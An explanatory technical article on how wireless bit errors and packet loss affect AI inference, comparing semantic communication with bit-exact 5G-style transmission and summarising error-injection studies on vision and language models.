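# Semantic communication and bit-exact transmission for AI inference: how channel errors change a model's answers

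## How data reaches a model over a noisy link

Many AI systems run inference (the step in which a trained model turns an input into an answer) on a different machine from the one that gathers the input. For example, a phone, car or factory camera may send data over a radio link to a neural network on a server, which returns a label, a detected object or a paragraph of text. Radio links are noisy, so some bits arrive changed. Conventional networks use bit-exact transmission, which accepts a block of data only if every bit is correct, and they use bandwidth, transmit power and time to correct errors. Semantic communication covers designs that drop this requirement and judge a link by whether the meaning or usefulness of the data survives. Task-oriented communication is a type of semantic communication that judges a link by performance on a stated task, such as the accuracy of an image classifier.

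The choice between semantic communication and bit-exact transmission depends on how wrong bits change a model's answers. That depends first on which wrong bits reach the model, and ordinary networks filter out nearly all of them.

### What the device sends

The simplest choice is to send the input itself. A typical input for an image classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours at 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits, and the device normally compresses it before sending it. The server receives a close copy of what the camera recorded and can run any model on it.

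A device with some computing power can instead run part of the model. In split inference, the device computes the first layers of a neural network and sends the last of those layers' outputs, called features, to a server that computes the rest. *Semantic Split Inference for Remote Modulation Recognition* (2026) does this for a sensor that must identify the type of radio signal it receives. Sending a raw recording of N samples would take 2N numbers, because each sample has two components. Each stage of the network halves the length of the signal but keeps w parallel channels, so after k stages there are w × N/2^k features. With 64 channels, for example, it takes five stages to get back down to 2N. Features can therefore outnumber the input values, and the design compresses them into a shorter report before sending. The length of that report determines how much the sensor transmits, while the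 split depth determines how much it computes. The split depth may also affect reliability. In the simulations of *Collaborative Edge Inference via Semantic Grouping under Wireless Channel Constraints* (2025), channel errors changed accuracy little at some split points, but the two lowest-numbered ones were more fragile.

A device often sends a remote language model text or tokens (the numbered word fragments that the model reads). Text takes far fewer bits than images, and a 300-character prompt takes only 2,400. *SkillCom* (Fu, Xiao and Skoglund, 2026) reduces the amount sent further. A language model at the sending end condenses a document into small units of text, the link carries each unit separately, and a model at the receiving end answers a question from the units that arrive.

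### Compression, coding and modulation

A phone might compress a photograph to 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. Compression, also called source coding, describes data in fewer bits by exploiting its patterns. JPEG, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, then gives short codewords to common values and long ones to rare values. The compressed file is easily damaged by bit errors, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Driven Uplink for 6G*, attribute to the strong dependencies between its symbols. Because JPEG's codewords differ in length, one flipped bit can shift the point at which the decoder starts reading the next codeword, causing errors in the values that follow.

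Channel coding then adds redundancy back in a form that lets the receiver correct errors. Under the idealised conditions of the separation theorem, which a later section covers, compression and channel coding can be designed independently without loss. 5G protects its data with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. Each parity check requires a small group of bits to have an even sum, and the receiver searches for the bit pattern that fits both the noisy signal and all of the checks. The code rate is the share of transmitted bits that carry data. At the rate of 1/3 that Xu and colleagues use for their 5G baseline, a block of 8,448 data bits becomes about 25,300 transmitted bits.

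Modulation turns these bits into symbols, short stretches of radio wave with a set amplitude and phase. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two symbols and carries one bit per symbol, QPSK has four and carries two, and 64QAM has 64 and carries six. Fitting more symbols into the same power range brings them closer together, so less noise is enough to make the receiver mistake one for its neighbour.

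A 5G link picks modulation and code rate jointly. The standard set in ETSI's *TS 138 214* (2025), the European edition of a 5G specification, has 15 usable settings. The lowest, QPSK with a code rate of 78/1024, delivers 0.15 data bits per symbol, and the highest, 64QAM with a rate of 948/1024, delivers 5.55. The photograph needs about 5.3 million symbols at the lowest setting and about 144,000 at the highest. Exact delivery over a poor channel therefore takes about 36 times as many symbols, and error-tolerant designs are mainly meant to reduce that number.

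### Noise and the bit error rate

The standard model of a noisy channel adds a random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to every symbol. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the received signal power divided by the noise power. Engineers quote it in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and each additional 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio. The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of bits that the receiver gets wrong. A BER figure needs to specify whether it was measured before or after error correction, because the two can differ by many orders of magnitude.

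BPSK shows how the two quantities relate. The sender transmits +√Eb for a 1 and −√Eb for a 0, where Eb is the energy spent on each bit. The noise has variance N0/2, where N0 is the noise power per unit of bandwidth. The receiver looks only at the sign of what arrives, so it errs when the noise exceeds √Eb in the wrong direction. The chance of that is the tail of the bell curve:

BER = ½ erfc(√(Eb/N0))

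Here erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way of writing that tail, and BER is the bit error rate before any correction. Eb/N0 equals the SNR times the bandwidth divided by the bit rate. The two are equal for uncoded BPSK at one symbol per second per hertz, and Fu and colleagues write the formula with SNR directly. With QPSK and a rate-1/3 code, however, each symbol carries only two-thirds of a data bit, so Eb/N0 per data bit is 1.8 dB higher than the SNR. Papers in this field use both quantities, sometimes under the same name, and a difference of that size can be as large as the gain a paper reports.

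### From wrong bits to failed blocks

Networks handle data in blocks, and a bit-exact system has no use for a block with even one wrong bit. If each of n bits is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the block has an error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A block of 10,000 bits has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error at a bit error rate (BER) of p = 10^-4, and about a 1% chance at p = 10^-6. The following results come from substituting the BPSK formula into the block formula, with no error correction.

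| Eb/N0 | BER before correction | Chance that a 10,000-bit block has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dB | 7.7 × 10^-4 | over 99.9% |
| 8 dB | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 85% |
| 9 dB | 3.4 × 10^-5 | 29% |
| 10 dB | 3.9 × 10^-6 | 4% |
| 11 dB | 2.6 × 10^-7 | 0.3% |

Doubling the transmit power, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 8 to 11 dB, increases the block's chance of arriving without errors from almost zero to almost one. A good channel code makes this transition steeper and moves it to a much weaker signal.

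The formula also explains why Fu and colleagues send text in small units. Their simulated link detects errors but cannot correct them, so it drops any unit with a wrong bit. At 7 dB and their code rate of one half, a 50-character unit with the top score on their robustness scale takes up 800 bits (lower scores lengthen the code), and the link drops it 46% of the time. A 300-character block with the same score takes up 4,800 bits, and the link drops it 98% of the time. Small units fail separately, so the receiving model can still use the ones that get through.

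The assumption that bit errors are independent is weak. Interference and fading (the rise and fall of signal strength as people, vehicles and reflections move) produce errors in bursts, so a given average bit error rate (BER) damages fewer blocks more heavily than independent errors would. Errors that remain after LDPC decoding also cluster, since the decoder usually either recovers a block completely or leaves many wrong bits in it. The average BER after correction is therefore a poor guide to the errors in a typical damaged block. Studies that flip random bits at that average rate test milder, more evenly spread damage than a failed decoder produces.

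### Checksums and retransmission

To let the receiver check whether decoding worked, the sender computes a short checksum from the data, called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), and appends it to the block. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two checksums. A 24-bit CRC, the length that 5G attaches to its larger blocks, misses roughly one in 17 million randomly corrupted blocks.

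If the check fails, the receiver asks for the block again. 5G does this with hybrid automatic repeat request (HARQ), which combines retransmission with error correction. According to the *HARQ* clause from 3GPP, the consortium that writes the cellular standards, HARQ ensures delivery between the two ends of the physical layer. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025), a study of remote-control links for drones, covers several variants. In the simplest, the receiver discards the damaged packet and waits for a new copy. With Chase combining, it keeps the noisy signal and adds the second copy to it. Two equally good copies double the SNR, a gain of 3 dB, which was enough in the table above to cut the failure rate from 85% to 0.3%. 5G more often uses incremental redundancy, in which each retransmission adds parity bits and so makes the code stronger. Conventional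 networks thus already use damaged blocks to help decode later attempts, but they don't pass those blocks to the application.

Because a second attempt is so effective, networks let the first one fail fairly often. The usual figure is 10%, which comes from the rule phones follow when they report channel quality. Under clause 5.2.2.1 of the specification that ETSI publishes, a phone reports the highest setting at which the probability of a block error would be no more than 0.1. For services that need high reliability, the network can configure a different table with a limit of 0.00001, and 3GPP's *CQI and MCS* clause pairs that table with more heavily protected transmission settings. The rule covers reports about the downlink and does not require a base station to operate at 10%. For the uplink, which carries the phone's photograph, the base station chooses the setting itself.

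In practice, a feedback loop keeps the error rate near a target, as *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes. The base station raises its estimate of channel quality a little after each successful transmission and lowers it after each failure. The ratio of the two steps sets the long-run failure rate, so a 10% target requires a downward step nine times the upward one.

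The photograph is cut into 80 blocks of 10,000 bits. At a 10% failure rate, about eight blocks fail on the first attempt, and the chance that all 80 succeed on that attempt is 0.02%. *Adaptive Semantic Communication with Residual Quantization for Resilient Vehicular Networks* (2026) models the total transmission time as the sum, over all blocks, of the number of attempts multiplied by the time for one block. If repeats failed as often as first attempts, the photograph would take about 89 block times on average instead of 80. This 11% overhead is a weak reason to abandon exact delivery. Retransmission is a bigger problem when there is a deadline, because each repeat also waits for decoding, for the feedback message and for a free slot. *Delay Violation Probability Modeling for 5G Systems with HARQ Operation* (2026) includes all of these in a packet's delay, along with queueing time, and calculates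 how often the total exceeds a target. In that model, the sender discards a packet after a fixed number of failures.

### Missing data and wrong data

A model behind a conventional network receives correct data, late data or gaps, and almost never flipped bits. Despite its name, 5G's *Packet Error Rate* counts lost packets. 3GPP defines it as an upper bound on the share of packets that the sender's link layer has processed but the receiver's link layer fails to deliver to the layer above. Internet protocols also guard against damaged data. TCP, which carries most web traffic, resends packets that are damaged or lost. UDP, which many live applications use, drops any packet that fails its checksum and doesn't resend it.

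By default, an ordinary 5G or Wi-Fi connection does not pass on damaged data, but much of the research on semantic communication leaves this out. A common experiment adds noise to the transmitted symbols, or flips bits at random, and gives the result directly to a neural network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SITP*, object that packet loss usually does more damage than bit error in practical networks, and that most studies miss it because they stop at the physical layer. The objection seems right for anything that runs over an ordinary 5G or Wi-Fi connection, since a curve of accuracy against BER shows what would happen if the network did pass on damaged data.

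When data is missing, a receiver can either fill the gaps or discard the inputs that contain them. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) replaces missing features with zeros, and tests loss rates of 25, 50 and 75% by deleting individual values at random. Real packets carry runs of neighbouring values, so real losses would be more clustered. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) simulates the data feed from a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, to a model that reads the measurements in overlapping windows of 128 samples. One dropped packet removes 20 samples. The simulator never interpolates, and marks the two windows that overlap the gap as invalid. Two inferences are lost, but none of the remaining ones use made-up data.

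Flipped bits can reach a model over simple radios, such as cheap telemetry links, which may have no error control. Some research systems, such as the modulation-recognition sensor described earlier, send features as signal amplitudes rather than as bits that could be checked for errors. Channel noise then directly changes the numbers that the server's half of the network receives.

When a deadline leaves no time to resend a damaged block, the receiver can drop the block or use it as it is. For some data, a damaged block is better than none. Cellular engineers have long allowed for this choice. The 3G procedures reproduced in iTecSpec's *Elementary procedures* include a setting called "Delivery of Erroneous SDUs" (an SDU is a unit of data that one layer of the network hands to the next). The receiver must withhold units with errors only if this setting is "no".

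Finally, a designer can build the receiver to keep damaged blocks. Wang and colleagues propose a transport protocol whose checksum covers only the 8-byte header, which holds the addressing, not the payload. At a BER of 10^-3 after correction, a 1,000-byte payload arrives intact 0.03% of the time and the header 94% of the time. UDP would discard almost every packet, while the proposed protocol would deliver most of them, each with about eight wrong bits. The share delivered would be somewhat lower in practice because the headers of the other layers must also survive. The link layer's CRC must ignore the payload too, which means changing the radio equipment as well as the software. Encryption and current standards add obstacles that a later section covers.

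### Three levels of communication problem

The idea that a message could arrive with errors and still do its job is as old as information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon set out the mathematics of reliable communication and put meaning aside, calling the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". As *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (Gündüz, Qin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates, Shannon's theory treats a source that picks among "I love you", "I miss you" and "I can't stand you" the same as one that picks among 1, 2 and 3, provided the probabilities match.

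In an essay that accompanied Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver distinguished three levels of communication problem. The technical level concerns how accurately the symbols arrive, the semantic level how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness level whether that meaning leads the recipient to act as the sender wished. Bit error rate (BER) and block error rate belong to the technical level, while the accuracy of a classifier at the far end of the link belongs to the effectiveness level. A change in either error rate does not necessarily change the classifier's accuracy.

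Semantic communication proposes to design the link for the upper two levels. The sender extracts and transmits what the receiver needs, and the receiver tolerates errors that leave the meaning or the decision intact. For example, a car can avoid a pedestrian without receiving every pixel of the video. Defining precisely what counts as intact is difficult. Gündüz and colleagues treat semantics as a distortion measure, a function that scores how far a received message falls short of the one sent, and argue that, given such a function, the rest is ordinary information theory. They concede that the function may be impossible to write down for natural language, and look to machine learning to approximate it. Maric (2026), reviewing the field four years later in *Semantic Communications*, still finds no single accepted measure of semantic fidelity. Task accuracy largely avoids this problem, which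 is one reason to prefer it when the receiver is a model with a defined job.

### The cliff effect and graceful degradation

In separate coding, the designer builds compression and error protection independently and connects them by a stream of bits. While the channel is better than the code requires, the receiver recovers every bit, and a stronger signal does not improve the output. Once the channel falls below that point, decoding fails, the compressed file becomes unreadable, and quality collapses within a decibel or so, which is called the cliff effect. Joint source-channel coding (JSCC) instead uses one code, often a trained neural network, to both compress and protect the data. A central aim of JSCC is graceful degradation, in which quality falls gradually as the channel worsens.

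Xu and colleagues simulate both behaviours for images. Their 5G baseline, JPEG with a rate-1/3 LDPC code, delivers a picture only when the SNR exceeds 0.5 dB, whatever the compression rate. Their JSCC network, trained at 0 dB, still delivers one below that threshold. They score its pictures by how closely the content matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.9 is the pass mark. The score falls gradually, from 0.94 at 0 dB to 0.65 at −6 dB, but it drops below the pass mark well before −6 dB. A gradual decline can also be harder to handle than a collapse, because the receiver can detect a collapse from a failed checksum but gets no such warning when a picture is slightly wrong.

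The SNR at which exact delivery fails is also a design choice. The baseline kept its rate-1/3 code at every SNR, but the standard 5G code rates go down to 78/1024, which would allow exact delivery at a lower SNR by sending more symbols. A real base station switches to lower rates as the channel worsens, so the user's link slows down well before it fails.

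## Measuring how bit errors change what vision models answer

A link that lets wrong bits through is good enough for a task if those bits rarely change the model's answer. To test this, researchers deliberately corrupt the data and record how far the model's accuracy falls.

### The error-injection experiment

The experimenter first records the accuracy of a trained model, such as an image classifier, on undamaged test images with known labels. The experimenter then chooses what crosses the link (pixels, a compressed file or the features of a split network) and converts it into bits as the transmitter would. A program flips each bit with a fixed probability, the bit error rate (BER), and passes the result to the receiver's decoder and model. Repeating this at several BERs gives a curve of accuracy against BER.

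Each point on the curve needs several runs with different seeds, because the result depends on which bits flip. At a BER of 0.01%, a 10,000-bit file has one flipped bit on average, but 37% of files have none. Vaisman, Pomerants and Lapid (2026), in *On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors*, tested image compressors at BERs from 10^-6 to 10^-1 and damaged every image ten times at each rate. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BitFlat*, used five random error patterns per image and applied the same five to every method to compare the methods image by image.

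Vaisman and colleagues leave damaged files that no longer open out of their picture-quality scores and report their share separately. For conventional compressors and most trained ones, that share passed 80% at a BER of around 1%. In a test of a classifier, a file that doesn't open should count as a wrong answer, since averaging only the surviving files makes the most fragile formats look better than they are. Accuracy also stays the same when an error turns one wrong label into another. Counting how often the damaged input gets the same label as the intact one captures these changes.

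### Choices that change the curve

The same model can look robust or fragile depending on the test setup. The most common confusion is whether the bit error rate (BER) applies before or after error correction. *Zero-shot diffusion image compression with sectioned codebooks and one channel code* (Padhya, 2026) sends an image as 26,136 bits, with a code that can correct up to 309 wrong ones. At a BER of 1% before correction, about 261 bits arrive wrong, and the code fails for about one image in 500. At 1.2% it fails for 59% of images, and at 1.5% it fails for all of them. A model behind this code receives either no errors or an error rate of about 1.2% or more, so testing it at a BER of 0.1% after correction would describe a case that hardly ever arises.

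The pattern of errors also matters. Vaisman and colleagues flip bits independently and list this as a limitation, since real channels also produce bursts. Padhya simulates bursts with a channel that switches between a good state, which flips nothing, and a bad state, which flips each bit with probability one half. At an average BER of 1%, a code designed for independent errors lost 10% of images when bursts averaged 8 bits and 28% when they averaged 512. Longer bursts did less damage to a compressor that writes its data as short, separate fields, because a burst that hits one field many times still ruins only that field. Tests with independent flips would therefore overestimate how well the first design handles bursts and underestimate how well the second does.

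The way image patterns are numbered for transmission can change how much bit errors affect a vision model's answers. In *Channel-Aware Codebook Design for Task-Oriented Token Communication Over Wireless Networks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn an image into tokens, each of which points to one of 16,384 entries in a table of learned image patterns, and send each token as 14 bits. At a bit error rate (BER) of 1%, a token arrives wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^14, or 13%, however the table is numbered, but the numbering affects which wrong pattern the receiver gets. Wu and colleagues searched for a numbering that keeps the damaged picture close to the original. Object detection on the received images improved by 1.72 points of average precision, from about 12 to 14 on a scale of 100, with the same number of bits and no retraining.

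### What one flipped bit does to compressed features

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SemanticNN*, measured the harm from bit errors when a device can do very little computing. Their STM32 microcontroller has less than 1 MB of memory, while ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, needs at least 100 MB. The device therefore runs only ResNet-50's first layer, a convolution, and sends the resulting features to a server that runs the rest. The tests covered bit error rates from 0.01% to 5%.

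One method tested, DeepCOD, compresses the features and then applies Huffman coding, a type of variable-length coding that JPEG also uses. At a BER of 0.01%, or about one flipped bit, about 10% of the features became unrecoverable and accuracy fell by about 20%. At 0.5%, about 30% of the features were corrupt and accuracy was nearly 5%. The test used an error-tolerant decoder, which skipped a bit and tried to realign when it reached an invalid codeword.

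Raw images and uncompressed features lost about 40% in accuracy over the tested range, but they tolerated far more bit errors than the Huffman-coded features, where a single flipped bit caused half as large a loss. An uncompressed image took 588 KB, or 4.8 million bits, so a BER of 0.01% flipped about 480 bits and a BER of 5% flipped about 240,000.

588 KB is exactly 32 bits for each of the image's 150,528 pixel values, although cameras normally record 8. This suggests that the test sent pixels as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which probably makes raw images look more fragile than they are. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit pixel value changes its brightness by at most half the range, but flipping certain bits of a floating-point number changes it by an enormous factor, as the next section explains.

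To check that the BERs they tested were realistic, Huang, Gao and colleagues measured two real links. On an outdoor link using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio for sensors, the BER varied from 1.1% to 6.8% with distance. On indoor Wi-Fi, it varied from 0 to 3.53% with distance, obstacles and differences in height. The LoRa link had no error control. Even at a BER of 1.1%, a 100-byte packet would arrive intact only about once in 7,000 attempts, so a bit-exact system would have to add an error-correcting code. Because an ordinary Wi-Fi receiver discards damaged frames, the measurements support the tested BERs only for a system built to accept uncorrected bits.

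### Why the damage spreads

A flipped bit in Huffman-coded features can shift where the next codeword starts, as it can in a JPEG file, because nothing marks the boundaries between values.

In a code where A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111, the message ABCD becomes 010110111. The table shows what the decoder reads if one bit flips.

| Bits received | Flipped bit | Decoded message |
|---|---|---|
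| 010110111 | none | ABCD |
| 110110111 | first | CCD |
| 000110111 | second | AAACD |
| 010110110 | ninth | ABCC |

Flipping the ninth bit damages one letter, but flipping the first merges A and B into a C and leaves the message one letter short. Of the nine possible flips, four (the first, second, fourth and fifth) move D to the wrong place in the message. If the letters stand for feature values that the server places in a grid in order, every value after the slip lands in the wrong position, even if the decoder reads it correctly. The decoder doesn't detect these four errors because the damaged bits still form a valid message.

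A fixed-length code avoids this. With A = 00, B = 01, C = 10 and D = 11, the message becomes 00011011, and flipping the first bit gives CBCD. Any single flip changes exactly one letter. But a fixed-length code can use more bits. If A makes up half of the data, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each, it needs 2 bits per letter, while the variable-length code averages 1.75.

*On the 3/4-Conjecture for Fix-Free Codes* (2007) distinguishes propagating errors, which make the decoder lose its place, from non-propagating ones, which damage a single codeword. Synchronisation markers can stop an error in one segment from spreading to the next. Some codes also let the decoder read backwards from the next marker to the error. Both remedies usually add bits. Huang, Gao and colleagues use fixed-length codes in their own system. DeepCOD with Huffman coding scored below 3% under errors, so they replaced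 the Huffman codes in DeepCOD and a second rival method before comparing both with their system.

### Harder compression makes each bit matter more

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model can often compensate for one wrong pixel. Compression removes this repetition, so each remaining bit affects more of the picture. Deng and colleagues compared compressors at around 0.1 bits per pixel, or roughly 26,000 bits for a 512-by-512 image. At a bit error rate (BER) of 10^-4, or two or three flipped bits per file, JPEG and the newer format BPG scored below 12 dB on PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel similarity. A good compressed photograph scores about 30 dB. At every higher BER they tested, from 3 × 10^-4 upwards, they could not decode any JPEG file. According to *Bitstream-Corrupted JPEG Images are Restorable* (2023), a JPEG decoder stops at the error and can't read the bits that follow.

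In *The Impact of Wireless Channel Errors on the Visual Quality*, AlAmri and Abhayaratne (2025) compared JPEG with three neural compressors that produce better pictures from the same number of bits. Over a simulated QPSK link, the neural compressors' image quality was below 16 dB whenever the SNR was under 12 dB, and above 26 dB once the SNR reached 14 dB. A few flipped bits per file were enough to make them fail. With QPSK, an SNR of 12 dB per symbol is 9 dB per bit, which gives a BER of 3.4 × 10^-5 without error correction, or about seven flips in a 768-by-512 test photograph compressed to half a bit per pixel. At 14 dB the average is 0.05 flips, so about 19 files in 20 arrive intact.

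In the same study JPEG degraded gradually, which AlAmri and Abhayaratne attribute to its independent blocks. Deng and colleagues did not find JPEG resilient, probably because they flipped bits throughout the file, including in the header, which the decoder needs to start. AlAmri and Abhayaratne's simulation probably left the header intact, since they obtained recognisable JPEG pictures at an SNR of 2 dB, where about one bit in ten is wrong.

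At a given BER, compression also helps because a shorter file has fewer bits for the channel to flip. In *Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged the same share of bytes in MJPEG and H.264 videos. MJPEG compresses each frame separately. H.264 saves more bits by predicting frames from one another, which lets an error spread to other frames. Five captioning models described the damaged MJPEG videos better than the H.264 ones, but five models that locate a person's joints did better on H.264 in nine of ten comparisons. The tests used different videos, so they don't isolate the cause, but they show that the more heavily compressed format isn't always worse for the task.

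Some of the harm from bit errors comes from the decoder rather than from lost information. In *Image Bitstream Fine-grained Understanding for Privacy-Friendly AIoT*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe pictures of dogs directly from the bytes of JPEG files, without decoding them. When the files were damaged, the model's average score for agreement with reference captions fell only from 0.634 to 0.608. The training set included damaged files, so an ordinary vision model would not have the same tolerance.

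### Images that arrive incomplete

Cavagna, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Communication Enabling Robust Edge Intelligence for Time-Critical IoT Applications*, designed an image format for devices that must meet a deadline and have no time to resend data. Like JPEG, it divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers called DCT coefficients. The first coefficient sets the block's average level, and the later ones add progressively finer detail. The device sends the first coefficient of every block, then the second, and so on until time runs out. The server then rebuilds the image from the coefficients that arrived and classifies it.

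Cavagna and colleagues tested two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNet-v2, on over 4,000 flower photographs in 5 categories and on Caltech 256, which has over 30,000 photographs in 256 categories. They also retrained each classifier on pictures with randomly missing coefficients. Averaged over every cut-off from 1 to 64 coefficients, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.7% on flowers and 50.3% on Caltech 256, while the retrained version scored 89.6% and 75.6%. Most of the gain was in pictures that had fewer than 20 coefficients.

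A flower image fills 36 packets, and the first two hold all of the first coefficients. When the link dropped five packets at random, the retrained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5% on flowers and from 81.7% to 66.9% on Caltech 256. These averages combine two cases. For a flower image, the five lost packets include at least one of the first two 26% of the time, which badly distorts the picture. Otherwise, the picture loses only detail.

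Cavagna and colleagues also flipped bits at a BER of 10%, first in all the data and then in all but the most important data. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50.

| Data kept free of errors | Share of the image data | Flowers, ordinary | Flowers, retrained | Caltech 256, ordinary | Caltech 256, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.3% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 44.2% |
| Signs of the first coefficients | under 0.5% | 50.2% | 78.3% | 17.5% | 51.6% |
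| All of the first coefficients | about 4% | 71.4% | 87.7% | 33.7% | 72.0% |

Keeping 4% of the data intact recovered 16 to 28 points of accuracy. At this BER, even an ideal code needs nearly two transmitted bits for each data bit, but protecting only 4% of the data adds only about 4% to the total. The ordinary model scored 47.3% on flowers and 14.9% on Caltech 256, but these scores aren't directly comparable because guessing would score about 20% among five flowers and 0.4% among 256 categories.

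### The split point

In split inference, the split point determines which values the channel can corrupt. Huang, Gao and colleagues compared five split points in ResNet-50 at BERs from 0.01% to 5%. Accuracy generally rose as the device ran more layers, and it was highest when the split came after the fourth and last group of layers. This is partly because that group outputs 100,352 values per image, against 802,816 for the first group, so the channel flips an eighth as many bits at the same BER. However, the STM32 can run only the first convolution, so the weakest devices have to use one of the splits most sensitive to bit errors.

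An early split can also lose accuracy without any channel errors. *Deep Semantic Inference over the Air* (2025) splits ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and compresses the features before sending them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, accuracy was 43.0% at the first split point, 68.4% at the second and 77.5% at the fourth, where it reached 99.5% of the unsplit network's accuracy. In one set-up at the second split point, adding channel noise lowered accuracy only from 65.9% to 64.3%, so much of the gap between split points probably comes from the compressor. An experiment needs to measure error-free accuracy at every split point to separate this loss from the effect of channel errors.

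### Devices that share features

Channel errors can also affect which data a model uses. *Collaborative Edge Inference via Semantic Grouping under Wireless Channel Constraints* simulates 16 devices in four groups, where the devices in a group view the same image. Each device has an 80% chance that a white patch hides 40% of its view. A device can request features from the others by sending them a query of 64 numbers. Every other device computes a matching score by comparing the query with its key, a summary of its own view that it doesn't transmit. The requesting device then combines the features it receives, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

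The simulated link drops whole blocks of 40 numbers rather than flipping bits, and the receiver fills the gaps with zeros, much as it might on a conventional network with no time to resend. Losing query blocks lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as losing feature blocks at a similar rate. A query takes up two blocks, so at a loss rate of 10% about 19% of queries arrive incomplete. A damaged query can lead the device to mix in features from a different image, while lost feature blocks remove some detail from the right image. Accuracy was also very poor when devices skipped the matching and averaged everyone's features.

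The simulation used a separately trained system for each loss rate, so its results show how much loss devices can tolerate when the designer knows the channel in advance. They also suggest sending the query reliably, which adds little traffic because the query is so short, and sending the features over a less reliable link.

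## How bit errors change the answers of language and multimodal models

A written prompt is much shorter than an image, so a noisy link damages it less often. At a bit error rate (BER) of 10^-4 after error correction, about one 300-character prompt in five contains a flipped bit. But a prompt has little of the repetition that helps an image classifier work despite a wrong pixel, so one digit or short word can determine the right answer. The harm also depends on whether the device sends characters, token numbers or the floating-point values that a model computes from them.

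### Characters

ASCII, the standard code for English letters and digits, gives each character seven bits. The code for 5 is 0110101. Flipping one of the last three bits turns it into 1, 7 or 4. The other four flips produce an equals sign, a percent sign, the letter u and an invisible control character. Across all ten digits, 30 of the 70 possible flips produce another digit, so a three-digit number has on average nine bits that, if flipped, would give another equally plausible number. At a BER of 10^-3 after error correction, about 0.9% of three-digit numbers would change in this way.

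*BER-Driven Semantic Resilience and Receiver-Side Recovery for Text Communication*, by Panebianco, Beritelli and colleagues, gives the example of "administer 10 mg" arriving as "administer 100 mg". The code for a space is 0100000 and the code for 0 is 0110000, so a single flipped bit can turn the space after "10" into a zero. The message then reads "100mg", ten times the dose.

Negations are somewhat safer. None of the 21 possible flips in "not" removes the word. Most produce a non-word such as "nov", and three produce another word ("lot", "jot" or "nod") that makes little sense in its place, so a reader can often guess the original. The risk for commands varies. For example, one flip changes "turn on the pump" to "turn of the pump", which a person or a spelling corrector could easily read as "turn off the pump".

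Panebianco and colleagues flipped bits at random in 50 English sentences without applying error correction, so their BERs correspond to errors that remain after correction on a real link. They counted wrong words and scored how close each damaged sentence was in meaning to the original. To compute the score, they used a model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and compared the lists. A score of 1 means no detectable difference.

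| BER | Words wrong | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^-4 | 3.3% | 0.963 |
| 10^-3 | 6.0% | 0.933 |
| 5 × 10^-3 | 23.4% | 0.792 |
| 10^-2 | 38.6% | 0.675 |

The error counts are close to what independent flips should produce. A five-letter word and its space take 48 bits at eight bits per character, and at a BER of 10^-2 at least one of those bits is wrong 38% of the time. The similarity scores are harder to interpret because, as Panebianco and colleagues point out, an average over whole sentences barely drops when a dose is changed. The average is still 0.93 at a BER of 10^-3. They also didn't test a model's answers on the damaged sentences, so it remains an inference that wrong words lead to wrong answers.

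### Token numbers

A device can also split the text into tokens itself and send each token's ID number. The vocabulary of BERT, an early language model from Google, has about 30,500 tokens, so each ID takes 15 bits. At a BER of 10^-3 after correction, about 1.5% of tokens arrive wrong, compared with nearly 5% of five-letter words sent as characters.

Each error does more damage, though, because it replaces the whole token. In BERT's lower-case vocabulary, "not" is number 2025 and "you" is number 2017, which differ in one bit, so "do not enter" can become "do you enter". A spelling corrector can't catch this because every word is spelled correctly. The receiver can tell that a number is wrong only if it matches no token, which is true of about 7% of 15-bit numbers. Because every number has the same length, the error doesn't spread to later tokens, whereas an error in a Huffman-coded file can.

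Wu and colleagues numbered image patterns so that a bit flip would select a similar pattern (see the previous section). The same approach could be harmful for text, because language models represent words such as "on" and "off", or "ten" and "hundred", in similar ways when they occur in similar sentences. Placing such words one flip apart would reduce the average error but make dangerous substitutions, such as "off" for "on", more likely.

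### Floating-point values

In split inference, the device sends the numbers that its part of the model has computed. Language models usually store them in a 16-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest, the mantissa, hold the digits. The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, and float16 has five and ten. A bfloat16 number with exponent field e and mantissa m has the value

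±1.m × 2^(e − 127)

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 has e = 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives e = 254, and the value becomes 2^127. The table shows what single flips do to 0.5.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^-20 | 0.002 |
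| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 | 0.5005 |

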